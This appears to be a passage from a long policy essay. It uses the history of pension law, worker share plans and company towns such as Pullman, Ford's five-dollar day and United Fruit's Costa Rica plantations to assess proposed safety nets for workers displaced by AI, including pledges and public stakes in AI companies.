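Congress responded with the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). Employers that offered a pension now had to hold the money in trust for the workers, report on the plan's finances and explain its terms to members. *Studebaker From Coupe to Coup*, an account by the law firm Carlton Fields for the act's fiftieth anniversary, presents the reporting rules as a way for employees to understand their pension finances. General Electric had volunteered much of that information in the 1920s, but few other companies had.

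The act required employers to pay each year for the benefits workers earned that year, plus an installment on any debt for earlier years. But it allowed 30 years to clear the debt for new plans and 40 for existing ones. Studebaker's schedule would have been legal, so the funding rule as first written would not have saved the South Bend pensions. Congress cut the repayment period to seven years in 2006 and lengthened it to 15 in 2021, when many employers wanted relief.

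The vesting rules gave most workers a right to their pension after ten years' service, which Congress later shortened to five. Studebaker's middle group already had a claim, but the fund lacked the money to honor it, so vesting was not their main problem. The rule mattered more to people whose plan was solvent but whose employer had let them go before they qualified. In *Reforming Private Pensions*, Cummings, a former lawyer for the Senate's labor committee, complained that many people worked ten, twenty or even twenty-five years under a plan and got nothing. Cummings also cited a plan started in 1950 whose assets would have covered less than a third of vested benefits if it had ended.

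The PBGC was the part of the act that most directly addressed what happened at Studebaker. Employers pay it premiums, and if a plan ends without enough money, the PBGC pays the members' pensions up to a legal limit, which was about $89,000 a year for someone retiring at 65 in 2025. It protects about 30 million people. Congress also made employers liable for part of any shortfall, and later for all of it, so a company can no longer abandon an underfunded plan if it can afford to pay.

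A guarantor can let employers promise more than they fund, because somebody else will cover the gap. The Employee Benefit Research Institute's *H.R. 3930 The Single Employer Pension Plan Amendments Act of 1983* described how the resulting higher premiums could drive away well-funded plans, which had the least need of insurance. The remaining plans would be weaker on average, so premiums would have to rise again. The basic premium rose from $1 per member in 1974 to $106 in 2025, and Congress added a further charge for underfunded plans. The agency has survived, but in 2021 Congress used tax money to rescue failing plans that each covered workers at many companies.

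### Did Studebaker cause the law?

Official histories tend to present the act as a direct result of the plant closure. The Department of Labor's *Studebaker plant closes* dates the reform movement's momentum to the closure. The PBGC describes the closure's effect on policymakers as powerful and adds that Senator Jacob Javits of New York introduced a reform bill in 1967 after recognizing that defaults threatened the private pension system.

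Wooten (2001), in *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business*, argues that the remedy was proposed before the South Bend shutdown. Studebaker had merged in 1954 with Packard, another carmaker, whose own pension plan failed a few years before the South Bend one. That failure convinced the UAW's president, Walter Reuther, that his members needed protection, and in the early 1960s the union drew up a proposal for "pension reinsurance", the forerunner of the PBGC. The union then used the shutdown to promote its proposal in Congress, so effectively that Studebaker became the standard example. In a later book on the act, Wooten gives much of the credit for its passage to a campaign, tied to Javits, that used the press and public opinion to overcome resistance from business and organized labor.

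The dates support Wooten. A committee that President Kennedy had appointed in 1962 was already studying private pensions when the plant closed, and Congress did not act until nearly eleven years later. According to a discussion at the Society of Actuaries, the bills in Congress by 1968 covered disclosure, the duties of the people who managed the money, vesting, funding and insurance against a plan's ending, of which Studebaker illustrates only the last two well.

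Studebaker was not typical either. Hartke said that close to 500 plans failed every year, which would be about one in 850 of the roughly 425,000 plans the country had in 1974. The true risk was higher, because that total includes plans that promised no fixed benefit. Most failures were small. The UAW told Congress that 20 plans covering about 4,500 of its members had ended in 1970, an average of 225 members each. Workers probably lost pensions much more often by changing jobs than through plan failures.

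Congress might well have passed a law on vesting and disclosure without Studebaker. It would have been less likely to create the insurance program, because business and many unions did not much want to pay for other people's failures, and Studebaker let supporters point to thousands of named victims in South Bend who had done nothing wrong. Hartke had tried in 1970 to attach pension insurance to a bill protecting the customers of failed brokerage firms, arguing that workers deserved as much protection as investors, but Congress protected the investors first.

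### From guaranteed pensions to individual accounts

A guaranteed pension, or defined benefit plan, pays a set income for life. An individual account, or defined contribution plan, pays out what the worker and employer have put in, plus what the investments have earned. In 1975 about 27 million American workers in the private sector were earning benefits in guaranteed plans and about 11 million in individual accounts. By 2023 about 15 percent of private-industry workers had access to a guaranteed pension and about two-thirds had access to an individual account, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

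The change from guaranteed pensions to accounts moved risk from employers to workers. Pesando and Turner point out that a pension paid for life insures people against outliving their savings, which an account does not do by itself. Guaranteed pensions also carry risks, particularly for people who change jobs, but accounts largely remove those risks. Accounts are prefunded, and the worker's own contributions vest at once. They also need no guarantor, because the employer has promised nothing beyond its contributions. Accounts therefore meet all three conditions, but they do not assure an adequate income.

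The case against regulation is that ERISA made guaranteed pensions more expensive and riskier to offer. Employers faced premiums, compulsory funding and liability for shortfalls, and could avoid all three by offering individual accounts instead. Growth in the total number of pension plans did slow. EBRI's *The Current Health and Future Prospects for Defined Benefit Pension Plans* counted 745,000 by late 1982, a rise of 75 percent in the eight years after the act, compared with 219 percent in the eight years before. But the count combines guaranteed pensions with individual accounts, and rapid growth from a small base usually slows anyway.

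Other causes also contributed to the shift from guaranteed pensions to individual accounts. Section 401(k), a 1978 tax provision, turned out to suit such accounts, and jobs moved away from large unionized manufacturers, which had been the most likely to offer guaranteed pensions. The economists Alan Gustman and Thomas Steinmeier attributed about half of the early shift to this movement of jobs. Canada also moved toward individual accounts, as Pesando and Turner note, although most of its provinces have no equivalent of the PBGC. This suggests that the guaranty program was not the only cause, though Canada introduced its own pension regulation in the 1960s. Regulation probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway, especially among employers that were already reluctant to carry the risk.

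The loss to workers is also easy to exaggerate. ASPPA, a trade association for people who run retirement plans, argues that the days when everyone had a pension "never really existed for most". Its members earn their living from the present system, but the record supports this part of its argument, since many workers under the old plans left too soon to collect anything.

### Testing the AI companies' pledges

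Any private company's promise of money can be tested against the same three conditions: whether the company has put the money beyond its own reach, whether particular people hold a claim they cannot lose, and who pays if the company cannot. A government program can manage with less prefunding because a government can raise taxes in a bad year.

| Pledge or proposal | Money out of the company's reach | Displaced workers' legal claim | Who pays if the company fails |
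|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "substantial financial backing" for its policies | None | None | Nobody |
| Anthropic's $200 million research fund | Only grants already paid | None, except under the terms of a trial | Nobody |
| OpenAI's reported 5 percent stake | All of it, once OpenAI transfers the shares | Only if Congress creates one | Nobody, unless Congress adds money |
| Wage insurance, if Congress enacts it | Not needed | Yes, while the law stands | The government |

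Neither company has given displaced workers anything like a vested right. A research grant can be fully prefunded without entitling a laid-off claims clerk to anything. The reported gift of shares would be the best prefunded commitment, but a public fund could spend the income on roads instead of displaced workers.

Prefunding a substantial benefit would cost far more than the companies have committed. In Amodei's example, a paralegal's new job pays $15,000 a year less than the old one. To cover that gap for five years, a company earning 4 percent interest would have to set aside about $67,000 per person on the day of the layoff. Anthropic's whole $200 million would cover about 3,000 people, and covering 100,000 would take $6.7 billion. A company could instead pay out of each year's revenue, as the coal operators did, which would cost much less at first but carry the same risk of a shortfall.

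Vesting would need to depend on something other than years of service, such as a layoff in a listed occupation. Workers should then keep their right to benefits when they take a new job, unlike under the coal fund, whose pensions penalized miners who found other work. The fund would also need a rule for shortages. Studebaker's rule paid the people at the front of the line in full. A displacement fund that copied it might fully pay the workers whom AI displaced first and leave little for the much larger group displaced later.

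A guarantor is the hardest part of the pension system to copy. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation spreads the risk of failure over thousands of employers in different industries. A few AI developers could not do that, because a slump in AI would hurt them all at once. The government would probably have to guarantee their fund and charge them premiums.

Employers that found guaranteed pensions too costly under ERISA's rules could offer a different plan or none. If Congress tried to make AI companies' pledges binding, the companies could likewise make smaller or vaguer ones. Congress could avoid this by setting the contribution itself and collecting it as a tax on all AI developers.

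## Company shares as a safety net

A company that gives away shares hands over their value at once, so nobody has to trust it to pay later. OpenAI's reported offer of 5 percent of its stock would avoid this main weakness of the early company pensions, but the recipients would depend on the share price. Correlated risk is the danger that an asset people rely on for protection loses value when they need it. A steelworker who keeps savings in steel shares runs this risk, because a slump in steel can eliminate the job and shrink the savings at the same time.

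How serious the risk is depends on how pay and share income move in relation to each other. If W is a person's pay and A is their income from shares, the variability of the total is

Var(W + A) = Var(W) + Var(A) + 2Cov(W, A)

Var, the variance, measures how widely an amount varies around its average. Cov, the covariance, is positive if pay and share income tend to fall together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. If it is positive, owning shares makes a person's income less steady than pay alone. If it is negative enough, the shares make total income steadier, and investors call them a hedge. Much of the disagreement about AI shares is over whether the covariance is positive or negative.

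### Workers who owned shares in 1929

Just before the Depression, more than 800,000 Americans at over 300 companies owned stock in their employer, by the National Industrial Conference Board's count. Most plans let workers pay in installments from their wages. Employers said they wanted to encourage thrift, and they also hoped to discourage unions. Willard Fischer, an economist at New York University, condemned the practice because it concentrated a worker's risk in one company. A 1929 comic strip reproduced in History Matters' *Welfare capitalism and its conceits* mocked the illusions of workers who had bought shares. More than half of the companies in the Board's survey had first offered shares in 1921 or later, and the Board warned that nobody knew how the plans would fare in a depression.

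A machinist who put $500 into GM shares near the 1929 peak would have had about $50 left at the bottom, since the price fell 90 percent. By then GM had also dismissed half its workers.

In one survey of 99 companies, a majority would buy the shares back for what the worker had paid, usually with a little interest. That moved the loss to the company, as long as it had the cash. Many others had made no arrangement for workers who wanted to sell. Roughly half of the large workplaces that the Board surveyed in 1934 had ended their stock plans, but 19 of 50 companies in a Princeton study kept theirs going without a break. When Standard Oil of New Jersey asked participants whether to renew its plan, 88 percent said yes, though buying after the crash was a much better investment than buying before it.

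GM's savings plan combined shares with an ordinary savings account. A worker could deposit up to $300 a year at 6 percent interest, and GM added half the amount deposited, invested it in its own stock, and paid it out after five years. The savings account, rather than the shares, served as an emergency reserve. Moriguchi reports that management described the plan as such a reserve and that employees withdrew $35 million in 1930 and 1931.

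### General Electric's bonds

GE tried to keep its workers away from the stock market. In 1920 it offered them 50,000 shares, which they could buy through payroll deductions. The price rose sharply after the recession of 1921, and several workers sold at a profit. According to *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024), management then decided that workers needed protection from dangerous speculation. It stopped selling them GE shares and offered only bonds with a fixed return, issued by a new company, the GE Employees Securities Corporation. Workers chose one of the new company's directors, and the first one they chose was a socialist.

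The bonds ran for ten years and paid 6 percent interest. GE added another 2 percent as long as the original buyer kept the bonds and stayed at the company. The safe rate at the time was about 4 percent. In the late 1920s, more than 40 percent of employees took part, and they held an average of $800 to $1,000. A worker with $1,000 in bonds received $80 a year, or $60 after being dismissed.

The corporation invested the workers' money in GE stock and in the securities of large electric utilities, and soon became the largest holder of GE common stock. Utilities bought GE's generators, so workers who had lent to the corporation still depended on how well the electrical industry did.

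A bond nevertheless offers more protection than a share. Suppose such a corporation owes $100 million to its bondholders and owns securities worth $150 million. The securities can lose a third of their value before the bondholders are at risk. A 91 percent fall, like that of GE's shares, would far exceed that margin unless the corporation held enough safer assets or the parent company stepped in. GE lowered the plan's interest payments during the slump, so its bondholders lost some income, but they fared far better than shareholders.

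### Enron's retirement accounts

At the end of 2000, employees of Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, held about $2.1 billion in their retirement accounts, about 62 percent of it in Enron stock. The share price fell from more than $80 in January 2001 to less than $1 by early December, when the company filed for bankruptcy. Employees lost more than $1 billion from their accounts, and Enron dismissed about 4,000 of them the day after the filing.

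Enron employees had bought most of the company stock in their retirement accounts themselves. Enron also matched part of their contributions in its own shares, which they generally could not sell before age 50. For about two weeks in the autumn of 2001, while the plan changed administrators, employees could not sell anything in their accounts, and the share price kept falling.

An employee with $100,000 in Enron's retirement plan, invested in the average mix, would have kept about $38,000 even if the other investments had held their value. With a tenth of the money in Enron stock, the employee would have kept about $90,000. Federal law already limited employer stock to 10 percent of the assets in guaranteed pensions but exempted most individual accounts. In 2006 Congress gave employees the right to move their own contributions out of their employer's publicly traded stock at any time, and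 to move the employer's contributions out after three years of service.

Enron was an extreme case. About 25 million Americans, or 18 percent of employees, owned some stake in their employer in 2022, according to *Employee Ownership and ESOPs* (Blasi and Kruse, 2025), and most of their employers will never fail so suddenly. In a book covering the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has reviewed, Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse associate employee ownership with better company performance, greater job security and a higher chance that the firm survives. If they are right, owning shares in their employer may make workers less likely to need a safety net. But the benefit comes from sharing in the success of one's own workplace. A claims clerk who owned a few shares in an AI developer could do nothing at work to raise their price, and the developer's success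 might lead to the clerk losing the job.

### What a stake in AI companies would pay

The 5 percent stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, comes to about $125 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. A fund that is supposed to last can spend only about 4 percent of its value a year, which would be about $5 per person a year.

Under Senator Sanders's bill, a fund would hold half the stock of the largest AI companies. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) values that half at nearly $7 trillion, which implies a rough value of $14 trillion for the whole industry in June 2026. That total almost certainly includes technology giants whose value comes largely from other businesses, such as advertising and retail.

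The last column of the table assumes that the fund pays only people who have lost income and uses Amodei's example of a paralegal whose new job pays $15,000 a year less.

| Public stake | Value | Per US resident | 4 percent payout per resident | People whose $15,000 pay gap the payout would cover for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 | 114,000 |
| 5% of the largest AI companies | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 | 1.9 million |
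| 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 | 19 million |

Valuations have changed since then, but OpenAI would have to be worth eight times as much for its stake to come to $1,000 a person, which would pay out $40 a year. Giving the money only to displaced workers would make far more difference, because the payout from OpenAI's stake alone could then cover about a tenth of the 1.1 million long-serving workers whom American employers displace in a typical year.

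Sanders's estimate of $1,000 a year for everyone assumes that the fund pays out 5 percent a year, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). Payments to residents would use about $342 billion of the resulting $350 billion a year. Unless the fund grew quickly, little would remain for the housing and other public needs that *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) lists among the bill's aims.

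Fast-growing companies usually reinvest any profits and pay small dividends or none. An AI fund would probably have to sell shares every year to raise cash, and it would need to sell more when prices were low. The Nasdaq index, which consists mostly of technology shares, lost 78 percent between 2000 and 2002. After a similar fall, the payout from 5 percent of OpenAI would drop from $5 to about $1, and the payout from Sanders's fund from $820 to $180. If Congress had promised a fixed $820, the fund would spend 18 percent of its remaining value a year and run out in under six years unless prices recovered.

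### How Alaska and Norway do it

Altman has suggested the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, worth about $2 trillion in 2025, is the largest fund of this type.

| | Alaska | Norway | 5 percent AI stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties | The state's oil and gas revenue | Shares from AI companies |
| What it owns | Shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world | About 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, plus bonds and property, all outside Norway | Shares in one or a few AI companies |
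| Legal protection | The constitution protects the principal, but legislators set the dividend each year | An ordinary law, with parliament approving withdrawals | None until Congress writes it |
| Payout | Up to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, split between the state budget and dividends | About 3 percent a year on average, to the national budget | Undecided |

Alaska and Norway exchanged wealth that depended on oil for assets that mostly do not. In 2017 Norway's central bank advised the government to drop oil and gas shares from the country's fund, because Norway already depended so heavily on the price of oil. In 2019 the government decided to sell the fund's shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas. An AI fund that kept the shares it received would still depend on the AI companies that issued them.

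Modest payouts also help a fund withstand losses. Norway's fund lost 23 percent in 2008 without running into difficulty because the government takes little from it in an ordinary year. The guideline lets the government take more in a slump, as it did to pay for pandemic support in 2020.

Alaska's dividend has been less secure. Oil prices fell in 2014, and the state government, which relied on oil revenue, ran short of money. In 2016, with the state in recession, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The fund itself was sound, but the government controlled the dividend and needed the money at the same time as residents did. Congress could face the same temptation with an AI fund if job losses reduced its revenue from taxes on wages.

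### When AI shares would make up for lost wages

Workers in 1929 lost their jobs because business was bad, which also lowered share prices. AI could break that link. When an insurer replaces thirty claims clerks with software, part of what it used to pay in wages becomes revenue for the developer. If that happened across the economy, AI shares would rise as wages fell, and a public stake in those shares would hedge against the lost wages.

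Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which production needs both machines and instructions for the machines, which come from people or AI. Whichever grows more slowly becomes the bottleneck and earns a growing share of income. If AI can do every essential task, it can supply instructions almost without limit, so the bottleneck becomes hardware, meaning computing equipment and robots. Hardware's share of all income then rises toward 100 percent while the share of wages shrinks. For this reason they favor giving people capital directly, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

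The model supports the hedge argument, but for different shares. Most of the income would go to whoever owns the chips, data centers and robots, and a developer that rents its computing power could miss out on much of it. If AI remains a tool that people use, the model predicts that AI's share of income will shrink toward zero while labor's stays stable. AI company shares might then do badly, but workers would have less lost income to replace.

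Share ownership is also very unequal now. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for American ownership of listed shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. The people who depend most on wages therefore hold few shares, which is a good reason to want a public fund.

Shares in AI companies fail as a safety net if they crash while people are still out of work. Something like this happened with the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radios and sound equipment for the films that put cinema musicians out of work. An organist who bought RCA shares at their 1929 peak as insurance against talking films would have been right about the technology, but by 1932 the shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value and cinemas had not gone back to hiring organists.

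The hedge also fails if AI succeeds but the profits go elsewhere. Competition between developers could drive prices down until most of the gain reached the insurers that use AI, or their customers through cheaper policies. A foreign rival could also win the market. In either case, the clerk would lose the job without the fund gaining much. Since share prices already reflect investors' hopes for AI, a moderate success could still disappoint investors and lower the price.

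Even if company shares worked as a hedge against job loss, they might not pay out enough. The value of Sanders's fund would have to rise about eighteenfold to give every US resident $15,000 a year, and a 5 percent stake in the same companies would have to rise more than 180-fold. Paying only the people who lose work reduces the required increase to a plausible level.

A fund that owned shares across the whole market would avoid much of the risk of picking the wrong company. It would hold chipmakers, insurers and an AI developer's listed rivals as well as the developer itself, and a worldwide fund would also hold successful foreign companies. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund, which would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it, comes closer to this than a gift of OpenAI shares does. Diversifying would weaken the hedge if a handful of developers captured nearly all the profit,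 which is possible, but investors have no reliable way to pick those developers in advance. A general crash would also hurt a broad fund less than one that held only AI shares.

### A government that owns what it regulates

The US government already owns shares in technology companies, including Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). When news of OpenAI's offer emerged, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the possibility of regulatory conflicts. Neil Chilson had also warned about such conflicts.

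The larger the government's stake in a company, the more tempted it would be to go easy on that company, and a stake big enough to serve as a safety net is also big enough to make strict regulation unpopular. Suppose a safety rule delayed a product and cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent. A public fund with 5 percent of the company would lose about $4 billion, and each resident's yearly payout would fall by 50 cents, which voters would hardly notice. If new rules cut the value of all the largest AI companies by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each resident's payout would fall by $82 a year.

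The government already has a financial interest in AI profits because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Owning a small stake in AI companies would add to that interest without creating a new kind of conflict. But it would make the interest more visible, because a share price can react to a proposed rule within minutes, while lost tax revenue appears years later and nobody can trace it to one decision.

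American states have faced a similar conflict over tobacco. In a 1998 settlement, the big cigarette companies agreed to pay the states billions of dollars a year, indefinitely. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that this could bankrupt it. Attorneys general from more than thirty states supported its request for a smaller bond, because bankruptcy could have interrupted the settlement payments. But the payments did not stop states from discouraging smoking. They kept raising cigarette taxes in the same years, and smoking continued to decline.

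Norway separated ownership from regulation in 1972, when it created a state oil company and a directorate to oversee the industry. An American fund could do something similar by holding non-voting shares and leaving AI safety to an agency with no interest in the fund's returns. Under Sanders's bill, a single independent commission would instead manage the fund and have the power to block company decisions that hurt the public. To block a harmful but profitable decision, its members would have to vote against their own fund's income.

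## Dependence in company towns

People who live on one company's benefits can lose money by acting against it, just as a government that owns AI shares can. Dependence is how much a person would lose by leaving or displeasing a provider, and it can be high even when the benefit is small.

A retired cleaner may live entirely on Social Security, but her payments will still arrive if she moves to another state, quarrels with her old employer or campaigns against the government. A coal miner in a company house may receive much less help, yet he can lose his job, home and credit at the shop within a week if he angers the mine superintendent.

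A simple formula gives the size of a person's dependence, D:

D = V − (O − M)

A person's dependence on a provider, D, is V − O + M, where V is what the person gets by staying, O is what the best alternative offers, and M is the cost of moving to it. Suppose a job and a house in a company town are worth $600 a year to a worker, a similar job elsewhere is worth $580, and moving costs $30. D is $50, so the company can raise the rent or cut pay by about $50 a year before the worker would do better to leave. If a slump leaves only odd jobs worth $250 as the alternative, D rises to $380, and the company can take away much more even though it has given the worker nothing extra. A vested pension adds nothing to D, because the worker keeps it after leaving.

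### Pullman

George Pullman's company made and operated railroad sleeping cars. Between 1880 and 1882 it built a factory and a town on empty land beside Lake Calumet, 14 miles from its Chicago offices. The town had about 2,200 houses and apartments, as well as schools, a church, a theater, a library, parks and a shopping arcade. The company supplied the water and gas and pumped the sewage to a farm where it grew celery and cabbages for sale. Residents could only rent their homes, and congregations also rented their places of worship from the company.

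The company said it needed all this to attract skilled workers with families to a place with almost no houses. A historian quoted by WTTW, Chicago's public television station, thinks the town was "really about control". Both could be true, since pleasant housing can attract workers and make them afraid of losing it.

In the United States Strike Commission's *Pullman Company's Statement*, George Pullman recalled employing 5,816 men when the depression of 1893 began and paying them $305,000 a month, or about $52 each. Railroads then canceled their orders. The company closed its Detroit shops, moved their work to Pullman and took some contracts at a loss. Between September 1893 and May 1894 it cut wages by an average of 25 percent but did not lower rents or managers' salaries.

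Suppose a worker on average pay had spent $13 a month, a quarter of his wages, on rent. After the wage cut he earned about $39, and the same rent took a third of it, leaving him $26 for everything else, down from $39. The company replied that wages and rents were separate matters and that its reasons for cutting wages had nothing to do with being a landlord.

In March 1894, according to the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*, Pullman's employees organized for the first time and joined the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs. They voted to strike on May 10. The company then laid off the 600 employees who had not joined and kept its shops closed until August. It twice rejected arbitration proposed by the Civic Federation, a group of prominent Chicagoans, and in June refused to receive the union's committees.

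The union's members responded by boycotting trains that carried Pullman cars, which stopped most rail traffic in the West and Midwest for about a month. As Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike* recounts, a federal court ordered the union to stop obstructing the railroads, President Grover Cleveland sent in the Army, and Debs went to jail for ignoring the order. The strike failed, and anyone who wanted a job at Pullman afterwards had to leave the union. The federal commission that investigated the dispute estimated in *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute* that about 3,100 Pullman employees lost at least $350,000 in wages, or about $113 each, which was nearly three months' pay at the reduced rate. Other employers later responded to labor conflict by setting up company unions.

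The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* put the town's rents at 20 to 25 percent above those for similar homes in Chicago and nearby towns. It left the town's attractive appearance out of the comparison because beauty had little money value to employees who "lack bread". On these figures, the man who paid $13 could have rented a similar home elsewhere for $10.40 to $10.80.

The company said that nobody had to live in its houses. In *The Strike at Pullman*, which gives the company's side, George Pullman said that only a third of shop employees were tenants. The commission did not fully accept this defense. Workers believed that the company favored its tenants when work was scarce, so while it had empty homes, the fear of losing work kept tenants from moving out. If so, the extra $2 or so a month that they paid was partly a payment for job security. The commission reported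 this preference as a common supposition, not a proven policy, but workers who believed in it had the same reason to stay.

The commission saw a wider version of the same problem on the railroads. The 24 lines that met in Chicago no longer competed for switchmen, who moved cars between tracks, so a switchman who disliked the terms had no rival employer in the city. Economists call this monopsony, an employer's power to hold pay down because workers have few other places to work. The commission urged employers to recognize unions, consult workers and explain any wage cuts.

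The Illinois attorney general sued the Pullman company for doing more than its charter allowed. In 1898, a year after George Pullman's death, the state's supreme court agreed. The charter authorized the company to make railway cars, and the judges did not think it needed to own a town to do that. They reasoned that private builders and shopkeepers would have met the workers' needs so close to Chicago if the company had left them room. They accepted that its motives may have been partly charitable but held that one corporation should not own a whole town's streets, schools, homes and shops. The company had to give up the town, and by 1907 it had sold the houses.

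The judges distinguished Pullman from remote mines and sawmills, where workers might have nowhere else to live. Companies there could go on building towns.

### Ford's five-dollar day

Ford's car factory in Highland Park, Michigan, stood among ordinary city housing, but the company still influenced how its workers lived. In January 1914 it announced a wage of $5 for an eight-hour day, about twice what most of its workers had earned for nine hours. Assembly-line work was so unpopular that in 1913 Ford had hired nearly four people for every job it needed to fill.

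Less than half of Ford's $5 a day was a wage. The rest was a share of the profits, which the company paid only to workers who met its standards for life at home. Investigators from its Sociological Department visited workers' houses and asked about their savings, drinking, marriages and lodgers. If a man fell short, the company held back his profit share and gave him a few months to improve. If he did not, he could lose his job.

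Displeasing an investigator could therefore cost a worker more than $2.50 a day, but he would still earn about as much as other Detroit factories paid. Ford's workers were dependent because V was unusually high, and Pullman's because the slump had made O very low. The inspections were intrusive in either case, but a man could refuse Ford's offer and be no worse off than before. Refusing was harder once he had a mortgage that he could pay only with the full $5.

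Inflation weakened Ford's hold on its workers. Prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so the $6 that Ford was paying by 1920 bought no more than $3 had in 1914, and other employers had raised their pay. In the slump of 1920 and 1921, the company ran short of cash, closed the factory for several weeks and found workers much easier to hire. In 1921 it ended the profit-sharing plan and the inspections, which gave workers back their privacy, but they had no say in any of these decisions.

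### Coal towns, company stores and scrip

In popular memory, coal towns trapped their workers. West Virginia University's *Economic Control* describes families who relied entirely on the company store, paid inflated prices and had nothing left on payday, so they borrowed again. Scrip is private money or credit that an employer issues for use mainly at its own stores. Coal companies issued it as paper or metal tokens, and e-WV links it to long cycles of debt, especially among recruits whose fares the company had advanced.

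In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986), the economist Price Fishback compared this picture with company records and federal surveys from the early twentieth century. He found that most miners were not in debt to the store and that no company routinely paid them entirely in scrip. Scrip was an advance on wages they had already earned, and they received the rest in cash on payday. Citing Fishback's later work, Boyd writes in *The Company Town* that companies seldom let a debt run longer than two weeks and that most miners drew no more than 60 percent of their pay in scrip.

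Company stores charged slightly more than other stores. In 1922 the federal Coal Commission found that food in southern West Virginia cost 4.2 percent more at company stores than at independent ones. Food took about 45 percent of a miner's budget there, so the difference came to roughly $2 in every $100 a family spent. In Alabama the gap was 7 percent. Prices were also higher in mining districts than in cities, partly because of transport. Freight charges explained about half of the extra cost of flour in one West Virginia district.

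Fishback's explanation is that mines competed for workers. Miners moved often, and they considered a town's store, housing and schools as well as its pay. One nonunion operator attracted workers during a boom by cutting store prices "to the bone". The Stonega company in Virginia paid to bring in recruits between 1910 and 1923, but in a given year 16 to 37 percent of them left before doing any work, often to go to another mine. Its stores earned 10 to 15 percent of sales in profit before 1916 and about 6 percent afterwards. Companies that offered better sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 percent less, which suggests that miners were in effect paying for it through lower wages.

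There is also evidence against Fishback. The 1910 census found many mines that spent more on mining than they earned from it and stayed in business by selling goods to their workers. Companies also sold miners the black powder they needed for blasting, at an average markup of 62 percent.

The economist Boyd compared prices between regions as well as between neighboring stores. In the early 1920s, 65 to 80 percent of miners in southern Appalachia lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 percent in most of the Midwest. Food prices were as much as 15 percent lower in districts where few miners lived in company towns, and real incomes were about 70 percent higher in Illinois than in southern West Virginia. Boyd concludes that miners moved easily between mines in the same district but not between districts. Competition may therefore have stopped one mine from charging more than its neighbors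 without raising living standards across the district. But Illinois also had a strong miners' union, which probably explains a good part of its higher pay.

Average prices also reveal little about what happened when miners displeased the company. A miner's right to his house lasted only as long as his job, and the company could usually end the lease with five days' notice. Companies evicted strikers, and some kept peddlers and deliveries from independent stores out of the town. Fishback's evidence shows that miners could often leave without losing much, but not that they could protest as safely.

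Company towns declined as cars and highways spread, because miners no longer had to live beside the mine. Laws against scrip had less effect. According to e-WV, legislators had regulated it since the late 1800s, but companies found ways to keep using it.

### Bananas and coffee in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company had a much more isolated workforce. From 1899 to 1984 the American firm grew bananas in Costa Rica on a land concession that covered almost a tenth of the country. It was the only employer on that land and required its workers to live there. A typical resident was born in the company's hospital, went to its school, shopped at its store and could expect to be taken to the cemetery in its railroad's funeral car.

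*Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020) estimates how living on the plantations affected people. Comparing the plantations with the rest of the country would mislead, because the company chose good land. The paper therefore compares the two sides of a stretch of the boundary that the government redrew in 1904. The new line roughly followed a river but went around existing plots to avoid splitting them, so the side a piece of land fell on was largely a matter of chance. Elevation, slope and temperature were much the same on both sides, and almost nobody had lived there before the company came.

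The two economists compared 8,786 households within five kilometers of this line, using four censuses between 1973 and 2011. They counted a household as poor if it lacked adequate housing, sanitation, schooling or earnings. Overall, households on the company's side were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor, in an area where 48 percent were poor. The gap closed slowly, and about 44 percent of the 1973 difference remained in 2011, nearly thirty years after the company left. The difference disappeared when they repeated the test with imaginary boundaries two kilometers to either side, so it was probably not a gradual change across the landscape.

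United Fruit provided schools, hospitals and roads, and sometimes spent twice as much per student and per patient as the government did. According to its own reports, it did this to keep workers. In the 1920s managers complained that workers saved a little money and then went home or moved on, often to pick coffee, which paid well at harvest time. A 1925 report recommended schools, gardens and entertainment for workers' families because the company "must take an interest in our people."

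Households were less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011 in the parts of the concession where coffee had offered workers better alternatives in 1973. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the company invested because workers could leave. The final version, *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022, *Econometrica*), keeps this conclusion.

The 2020 paper also used a model to estimate the company's effect on Costa Rica as a whole. In the model, the company raised national welfare by 2.9 percent, but it would have lowered welfare by 6 percent if workers had been half as mobile. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. The boundary comparison shows only that people inside did better than their neighbors outside, who mostly could not use the company's hospitals. United Fruit also had a record of exploiting workers and manipulating governments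 elsewhere in Latin America. Still, the Costa Rican evidence is a serious point in favor of company provision.

The model also shows that United Fruit paid mostly in amenities and kept wages low when it had the local labor market to itself, but paid mostly in wages when it had to compete for workers on equal terms. Workers who leave can take their wages with them, but they lose access to amenities such as the company hospital.

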